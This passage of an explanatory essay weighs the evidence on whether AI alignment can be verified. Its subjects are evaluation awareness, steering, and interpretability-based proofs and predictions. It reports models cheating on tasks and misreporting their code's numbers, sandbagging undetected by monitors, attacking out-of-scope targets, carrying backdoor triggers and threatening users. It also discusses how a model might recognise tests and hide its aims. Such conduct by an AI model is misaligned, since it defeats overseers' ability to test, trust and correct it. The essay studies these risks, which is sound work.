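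Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives need not lead to a takeover. An AI would try to seize power only if its reasons for doing so outweighed its reluctance to use the necessary means and its fear of failing. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it. If the AI were less capable and reasonable safeguards were in place, a slight desire for more resources might not be enough to make it try.

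An AI's reluctance to seize power could come from motives about its actions rather than their results. For example, an AI that refuses to lie will not lie now even to avoid telling five lies later, whereas one that tries to minimise its total number of lies would. An AI could also refuse to seize power for reasons that no human would share. Safety depends on whether it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

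This becomes harder when developers also want the AI to pursue long-term results. If it has to earn money without breaking the law, it cannot use some profitable plans, and a capable AI may find a harmful plan that no prohibition covers. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem and that strange motives make it worse because they are harder to predict. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but thinks relying on it with AI systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

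The two sides also disagree about what present models show. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users, and many people took this as evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith argues that anyone who learns from such bad cases has to learn from good ones too. Probability theory supports this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's motives are dangerous, and that a certain test would produce bad behaviour 20% of the time if they are and 5% if they are not. Bad behaviour in one test should raise that estimate to 80%, while good behaviour should lower it only to about 46%. Good behaviour in ten independent tests should lower it from 50% to about 15%.

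These figures assume that dangerous motives would affect the test results. If an AI with such motives would behave well until it could take over, good behaviour is equally likely with or without them, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply similarly that the new situations that matter most differ from those in which models have done well so far. If that is so, ordinary bad behaviour such as Sydney's can't count for much as evidence either.

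Yudkowsky and Soares argue that models may keep behaving well while people can stop them, then pursue aims nobody intended once they are powerful enough. Carlsmith hopes that good behaviour will keep carrying over to new situations about as well as it has so far, at least until AI systems can do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. In late 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case of a model working against its developers to pursue a strange long-term goal. Models had misbehaved mostly to finish a task, to be helpful or while playing a recognisable character, though he warned that this could change quickly.

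Anthropic's security incidents in 2026 fit that pattern, because the company found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercises. But the incidents do little to settle the dispute, since none of these models was in a position to take over. If a model kept pursuing one odd aim across unrelated tasks, and the aim came from neither its instructions nor any familiar character, that would be evidence against Carlsmith's view. The strongest evidence for his view would be a model that could seize power and did not, but nobody can safely run that test.

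## What about situations too dangerous to test?

Developers can close many gaps in their tests once they know about them. They can collect X-rays of infants or move the coin to another part of the level. But they can't give a model control of a national power grid to find out whether it would misuse that control, because a failed test would cause the disaster they were trying to prevent.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a model on safe inputs, where even its worst action would do limited harm. They then have to rely on it to behave well on dangerous inputs, which give it a real chance of escaping human control. If it takes that chance, they may never be able to correct the mistake. Each new kind of dangerous opportunity requires another such step, but a success is some evidence that the method works, and a model that behaves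 well can help prepare the next step.

### Why the step is hard

Carlsmith doesn't think such a step has to be difficult in itself, as the example of Bob and the gun shows. But five further problems make it harder with AI.

Testers may misjudge what a model did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first took these for grading errors because the model explained its work convincingly. But the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to matter. If graders miss such cheating during training, they reward it. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether a model that learned to cheat on tasks would also try to seize power.

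Even when testers can recognise good behaviour, they may not be able to make a model produce it reliably. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email to redirect a model that reads it. Developers know that the model should ignore these instructions, and it can, but it doesn't always do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 such attacks succeeds, compared with 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

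Testers can't create some situations, even though they would be safe. One of Carlsmith's examples is a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. Testers who don't know the factors can't fake this, because a model could check any proposed factors by multiplying them. Fewer situations are also safe for testing as models become more capable. A conversation is a safe way to test an ordinary chatbot, but perhaps not a system that is extremely good at manipulating people.

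A model may also work against the test, a problem few scientists face. A model with hidden aims might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it, though this doesn't show that it is inclined to do so. Researchers have also trained models to behave differently when they encounter a trigger, and this behaviour survived safety training that didn't include the trigger. Barez and colleagues conclude that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against models that only appear to be aligned.

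The last problem is that a model's reasoning may be hidden. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do far more than those models without writing out any reasoning. If a model does badly on a test and monitors can see only its actions, they may be unable to tell whether it held back or lacked the ability.

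### Tests that the model recognises

Testers could try to get round these problems by making a model believe that it had a real chance to seize power when it had none. Carlsmith thinks that this would help enormously if it worked, but that developers can't count on it. A model more intelligent than its testers might realize the opportunity was fake and wait for a real one.

Current models can already detect many tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters even if a model has no hidden aims. Signs of a test can act as a cue, like the hospital markers on the X-rays, and training may have tied good behaviour to that cue. If so, a perfect test record would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

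In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the results of tests of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had often written that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real case.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether an interaction was a test, as Needham and colleagues (2025) did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while working on the original task. More recent safety reports include checks for signs of recognition during the task itself.

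OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had the new model write that turn, and used another model to simulate the software tools. It then searched the new model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Apollo Research, an outside group, searched GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

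*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's method also uses the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's recognition that it was being tested to a specific choice it made.

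| Test and measure | Later model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks: recognition in written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Apollo Research, six environments: recognition in written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| Anthropic, automated audits: score of 6 or more, as reported by cheema | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

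The rows cannot be compared with one another, but the rate rose in all three. Apollo compared its two models at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The type of test also matters a lot. OpenAI's replays began with real work. When a judge model saw a replay alongside the real version and had to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

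A single percentage can't describe how aware a model is of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. For instance, a model can be good at identifying tests without changing its behaviour much when a request looks like a safety test.

### How much does recognition distort the results?

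In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, as a simple model, that an AI system never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests and misbehaves in a share r of all of them, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests it does not recognise is

m = r / (1 − a).

With r at 0.17% and a at 50%, m is 0.34%, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of the system. With a at 99%, m is 17%. It is therefore important to know how often a model recognises a test without writing that down. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

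In OpenAI's replayed tasks, flags for serious misbehaviour fell by about 53%, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognition, the fall was about 57%. Stated recognition therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated recognition still could.

A more direct method is to change what the model is told. peralice added a line to the start of a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single environment, but they show that a newer model can look much better in a test partly because it responds to being tested.

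A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But in Anthropic's security incidents, Claude described the internet as simulated when it was real.

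### Changing test recognition inside the model

Researchers can also alter the recognition itself, using a method called steering. In a common version, they record a model's internal activity h on many test prompts and on many prompts from ordinary use. They then subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h in tests) − mean(h in ordinary use).

While the model works on a new test, researchers replace h with h − αd, where α sets the strength of the change. If d captures test recognition, the model should act more as it would in ordinary use, and adding αd should have the opposite effect.

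Steering changes what models write. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering a model with 32 billion weights could make it say it was being tested two to three times as often, or almost never. Random changes of matching size had neither effect. But a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model's internal activity can be used to distinguish tests from real use even when the model rarely mentions the difference.

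Checking whether the model's other behaviour changes is more informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer hints. The researchers could tell that this was the right direction because they had trained the model to behave differently in the two settings.

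Nobody had deliberately built such a difference into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that suppressing test recognition and related patterns made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful standing instructions. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. However, across six versions of this steering, the model generally behaved worse where its measured awareness was higher. If awareness simply kept bad behaviour in check, the model should have behaved better there, so the steering probably changed other things as well.

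Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, from one model to another. Anthropic reported that test awareness had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour so far, although the model's internal activity was largely enough to tell tests from real use.

Testers have no standard way to correct their results for a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves worse when they suppress that recognition by steering, the original result was probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, either recognition made no difference or the steering didn't fully suppress it. In a review of the Mythos 5.2 report, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

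### How much can safe situations teach?

Carlsmith's more hopeful argument is that developers can practise on safe situations that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose that throughout a model's training, developers have taught it not to press a button that would give it more computing power. Like power in general, the button would help with almost any task. The model has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will press the button when it does, developers can also leave fans of several other teams out of the training, then see whether the model ignores the button when it first meets each group. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans.

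The formula for a flawless test record applies to such trials if each new kind of situation counts as one test. After 20 kinds without a failure, the trials alone give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, on the chance that another kind drawn in the same way would go wrong. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 kinds without a failure. People can be far more confident than this about Dolphins fans because they know that fans of different teams are alike in the ways that matter here. They don't know that a real chance to take power is similarly like the situations developers can safely stage, and Carlsmith accepts that it may differ in important ways.

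The Moon landing is a limited precedent for getting AI right on the first try. Its engineers could use physics to predict from tests on the ground how their equipment would work on the Moon, but there is no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour in dangerous situations from its behaviour in safe ones.

Carlsmith also argues that a model needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. Developers can keep those situations few by limiting what the model has access to. They can also make a model more capable while it still has only safe options, then test it again before giving it dangerous ones, so that its capabilities and options don't change at the same time. A model's good behaviour also doesn't have to survive its transformation into a superintelligence, because the later stages never happen if it refuses an unauthorised chance to start improving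 itself.

This reduces what developers have to establish, but they need to know which situations will arise. In Anthropic's security incidents, a configuration error created a situation nobody had planned. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

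The argument from safe situations also depends on the model not working against its testers. Carlsmith thinks that if a model reliably follows instructions in safe situations and is hiding nothing, the remaining problem is much easier, though still possibly very hard. But he thinks it is especially difficult to establish that a model is hiding nothing. If developers train a model until their detector no longer finds scheming, they may only have taught it to hide its scheming better. Using the detector only to check the model after training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

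Carlsmith suspects that some "stepping into the unknown" will remain even with an honest model. He expects a deep understanding of how models work internally to let developers predict models' behavior in more situations.

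## What would full knowledge of the algorithm establish?

Nobody deeply understands a whole large model, but researchers have come close to that level of understanding with some very small networks. Those networks show what we can learn beyond test results by knowing the algorithm, and what remains uncertain.

### A network that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20 the answer is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

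The researchers then worked out how it did this. Like some of the networks that learned clock addition, it treats numbers as angles, but it uses five clocks, whose hands move at different speeds. On each clock, adding 1 to a number turns the hand by an angle w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and it adds a and b with two identities from school trigonometry:

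cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the clock with k = 14, for example, 100 moves the hand 44/113 of the way round and 20 moves it 54/113. Together they move it 98/113 of the way round, which is as far as 7 moves it.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five clocks, with slightly different weights. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer this is true on every clock. With a single clock, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. Using several clocks widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well on one clock usually scores badly on others.

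Several checks support this account. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

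Even so, the account did not explain how the middle layer multiplies the waves together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled a similar gap for networks that use the halfway point between two numbers on the circle. Each neuron in the middle layer acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate the area that the calculation needs. The researchers also found weaker waves that compensate for a flaw in the method, which is that when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is near the centre and hardly points in any direction.

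Anyone can run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs and count its mistakes, so no input has to go untested. The explanation can't measure accuracy better than that count, but it shows why the network is right about pairs it wasn't trained on. It also let Nanda and colleagues watch the method develop during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the clocks formed while the network's score on pairs outside the training data stayed low, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have seen no progress.

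An explanation would be more useful where it is impossible to check every input. For example, a network that added ten such numbers would have more than 10^20 possible inputs.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate a model is from an explanation of how it works, instead of by running every input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and check the proofs against the models' actual accuracy. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. They gave more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that got the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4.

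Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number, C. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design,

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for that network. The simplest program tries every input, which requires no understanding of the network. Other programs save work by using facts about how the network operates. For example, it is provably enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If a network gets all the relevant sequences made from 50, 30 and either 10 or 20 right, it must also get 10, 50, 20, 30 right.

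Programs that use less compute rely more on the explanation. They treat parts of the network as doing only what the explanation describes, and treat whatever is left over as doing as much harm as it could.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
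| Avoid going through combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the researchers could prove more of that accuracy in some rows than in others. The last two rows show the value of understanding, since using one more fact about the network doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

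The bounds weaken because small leftover errors add up. If 10,000 errors of size 1 are positive or negative at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 100. A proof that contains no information about how they combine has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs. One of their worst-case error estimates was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

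Proofs can also help to judge between explanations. Two groups had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. For permutations of five objects, their explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both earlier accounts described real patterns in the networks but left too much out, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either one alone.

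### How far such proofs had scaled by 2026

People had to write the early proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The bounds were meaningful within single layers, but the errors grew so large over the whole model that the overall bound was worthless. The researchers describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

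Researchers often study a readable stand-in for a model's layer, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of the layer itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates the largest possible gap between the stand-in and the real layer when the words in a given sentence can change to synonyms. It covers GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and several other small models. Retraining one stand-in using this calculation cut the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%. Yet Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of its twenty strongest features would stay among the strongest when the words changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Their method handles one layer at a time and does not yet scale to a full model.

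The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to allow for every way that the parts of a network could interact, including accidental ones that hardly ever matter. ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that whatever remains unexplained has no pattern until someone finds one, much as a person might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, a newly discovered pattern can overturn such an estimate.

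Full understanding is difficult even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Another, with 432, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can describe what several of its neurons do, but can't use those descriptions to adequately estimate the network's accuracy. The addition network is far larger, so ARC's standard for "full understanding" is stricter than the one that Nanda and colleagues used.

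ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* makes some progress on estimates with a method that calculates a network's average output without running it, more accurately than testing a sample of inputs would. So far the method works for networks with random weights, which have not yet learned an algorithm through training.

### That a mechanism exists, governs or is absent

Knowledge of a network's internals can support claims of very different strength. Researchers might show that a mechanism exists, that it governs the network's behavior on a whole class of inputs, or that the network contains no dangerous mechanism.

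To show that a mechanism exists, it isn't enough to match some of a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. Philosophers have long pointed out that if any matching is allowed, even very simple systems seem to carry out all sorts of algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require the match to hold when someone interferes with the network. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and τ the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. If i is a change inside the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, then

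τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

One example is an algorithm that takes two pairs of symbols and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One step records whether the first pair matches. If certain units in a network carry out that step, then changing them from "match" to "no match" should reverse the network's output, as it would in the algorithm. Researchers can show this reversal on a modest number of inputs.

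A mechanism can pass this test and still not govern the model's behaviour everywhere. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers who studied it before then could correctly describe the mechanism behind its good behaviour, and the model would still turn bad in 2032. To claim that a mechanism governs behaviour on a class of inputs, researchers have to show that nothing else in the network overrides it there. ARC gives an example from image classifiers, in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another. The connection alone doesn't prove how the second neuron will respond, because another neuron might cancel the signal.

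*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extending such claims to nearby inputs. The method takes something observed on one input, such as which words get the most attention, and certifies that it holds for every input within a set distance. This is useful against small disturbances. But an infant's chest X-ray differs from an adult's by more than a small disturbance, so guarantees of this kind don't yet cover many of the unfamiliar situations that matter.

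The claim that no dangerous mechanism exists is the hardest to support. Researchers can prove that a mechanism exists by finding one example, but to rule out dangerous ones they would need a complete inventory of the network, since any mechanism they hadn't examined could be harmful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, expresses the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model, make statements about all of them, and so begin to show that certain kinds of circuit are absent.

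A model that understands spy novels has to represent deception somehow, so researchers should not expect to find models with no features for deception. The useful claim would be that these features play no part in choosing what the model itself says and does. Showing this requires knowing how the features connect, as well as what they are. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a dangerous mechanism might involve many more than two features, each harmless alone.

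An inventory can also miss a mechanism because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. Earlier work suggested that networks trained to multiply numbers and take the remainder used a much messier method than networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because researchers had looked for the waves that suit addition. A mathematical tool suited to multiplication revealed a neat algorithm in a network that works with remainders after division by 113. The algorithm replaces each number with a kind of logarithm, so that multiplying becomes adding, as on a slide rule. If researchers can overlook the main algorithm of a small network, failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a large one is weak evidence that it isn't there.

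Even the 95.3% accuracy bound for the networks that pick the largest number leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the proof permits any answer. That could be good enough for an ordinary tool, but a single input could be enough to trigger hidden behavior. These networks are small enough that researchers can check the remaining inputs by running them. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

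### What would still be unknown

Even someone who knows an algorithm completely may have to run it to find out what it does. For example, one procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. Few people could guess this from the rule. But it is easy to prove that the procedure never gives two odd numbers in a row, because tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even one.

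Programmers may know every line of a chess program's code and still be unable to say which move it will make. But if the program always chooses from a list of moves, and they can prove that every move on the list is legal, they know that it will never make an illegal move, even if a neural network that nobody understands does the choosing.

An explanation can sometimes settle every output at once. ARC describes a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false, that always outputs "true". To confirm this, someone could try all 256 combinations, or notice that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half and that the last gate needs only one of them to be true. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data by a known procedure, are at the other extreme. ARC expects no explanation of their output to do better than treating it as random.

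A proved property is often more useful for establishing trust than a prediction. A hospital doesn't need to predict its software's output for each patient if it can be sure that the software will never recommend sending home someone with a collapsed lung. But proving a property requires defining it exactly. The rules of chess define a legal move, but no one has an equally exact definition of a misleading answer. The hospital would first need to define a collapsed lung in terms of the brightness values in an image.

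Knowing the algorithm also doesn't establish which inputs a network will receive. Gross and colleagues calculated accuracy assuming that all sequences were equally likely. Their networks' copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. About one in 7,000 sequences consists entirely of smaller numbers, so this weakness hardly affects the average. The 99.92% figure would mean very little for a user whose numbers were all that small. Someone who knew about the copying step could warn that user, but only if they knew such a user existed.

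Knowing an algorithm also doesn't show whether its results are what people want. Doctors could read the rule about asthma and pneumonia in plain words, but they saw its danger only because they knew that patients with asthma had received intensive care, which the model did not record.

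## Has anyone predicted unfamiliar behaviour from a model's internals?

A few groups have now tried to predict a model's unfamiliar behaviour from its internals, on systems ranging from tiny networks that process brackets to commercial language models. Researchers can do this without a full account of the network's algorithm. They study the model on familiar inputs, predict what it will do with an unfamiliar one, and run it to check. Lee and colleagues consider such tests the strongest form of evaluation, because a wrong prediction counts against the explanation behind it.

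### Brackets that two rules classify differently

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with its own earlier opening bracket.

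| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | valid | yes |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | yes |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | invalid | no |

Every training string passed both rules or failed both, so a model could get a perfect score by counting alone. The researchers varied the number of layers and attention heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind as the training strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like the one in the last row.

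The models disagreed on these strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, which is close to the nesting rule, though only three models rejected them all. Eighteen models judged each string by its first bracket, a rule the researchers had not planned for. That rule would have failed the ordinary test, so these models must have used something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

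To predict these differences, the researchers looked at how each attention head divided its attention among the positions in the string. They measured this attention from the marker after the last bracket, where the models classified the string. In `())())`, the running total is below zero at the third, fifth and sixth brackets. Counting alone doesn't require locating these positions, but checking nesting might. The researchers therefore searched for heads whose attention separated these positions from the others on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

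Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no qualifying head. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule and never had such a head.

A common score for predictions like this is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, it is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Looking for a qualifying head scored 0.85 on models that the researchers had set aside, but a simple formula that used only the models' training settings scored 0.95.

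The formula worked because it was based on data from other models with the same settings. When the researchers tested it on a new combination of depth and weight decay, its score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. Predictions based on the heads still scored 0.73. Looking inside the model was therefore most useful when no data from similar models was available.

### Why a good sign of a rule may not carry it out

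It would be natural to assume that the qualifying heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The result depended on the type of head:

- A violation-detecting head always attends most to the positions where the running total is below zero. Models with such heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as one would expect.
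- A sign-matching head attends to those positions only if the string ends below zero, and otherwise attends to the rest. Models whose heads did this on the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation.

The sign-matching heads were thus evidence of the nesting rule even though they worked against it, just as large brakes suggest that a car is fast even though they slow it down. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

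A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings also changed roles on unfamiliar ones, where they consistently favoured the below-zero positions. A researcher could have described such a head correctly from the familiar strings and still have been wrong about how it would behave on the unfamiliar ones.

The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also a poor predictor of its effect on unfamiliar ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. The models may have backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on others. So an engineer who disables a part and sees no change in the usual tests can't conclude that the part is unimportant.

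The same team studied 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. In the training data, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, as in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", which became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

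The researchers looked for an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so. Predicting each model's rule from whether it had such a head would therefore have been right for about 72% of the models, only slightly better than the 67% achieved by assuming that every model had learned the correct rule. Disabling these heads had almost no effect.

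### Predicting which answers are wrong

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model would follow. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted whether a model's answer to a particular unfamiliar prompt was correct. They mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, and relied on mechanisms that earlier research had identified.

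One of their tasks asks who receives something. Given "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Part of the known mechanism is a step that records whether the right name came first or second. The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has carried out this step properly:

1. Find the part of the model's internal activity that holds the step's result. To do this, the researchers swap activity between pairs of prompts and search for the part whose swap changes the answer as the mechanism predicts.
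2. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt, perhaps one with Russian names, and save the activity from that part. Suppose the model answers with the first name, so the saved activity should mean "first".
4. Insert the saved activity while the model processes a familiar prompt whose right answer is the second name. If the activity really means "first", the model should now give that prompt's first name instead.
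5. Repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate how often the answer changes as predicted.

One version of the final score is

f = (1/k) × (number of familiar prompts with the predicted answer).

A high score suggests that the model used its usual method on the unfamiliar prompt, so its answer is probably right, whereas a low score suggests that it reached its answer another way. Scoring needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when mistakes are rare.

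Another method, value probing, takes less compute because it skips the transplants. The researchers train a simple classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the same part of the model's activity. For each new prompt, they take the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. If it is near one half, the activity doesn't clearly fit either value, so they predict that the model will make a mistake.

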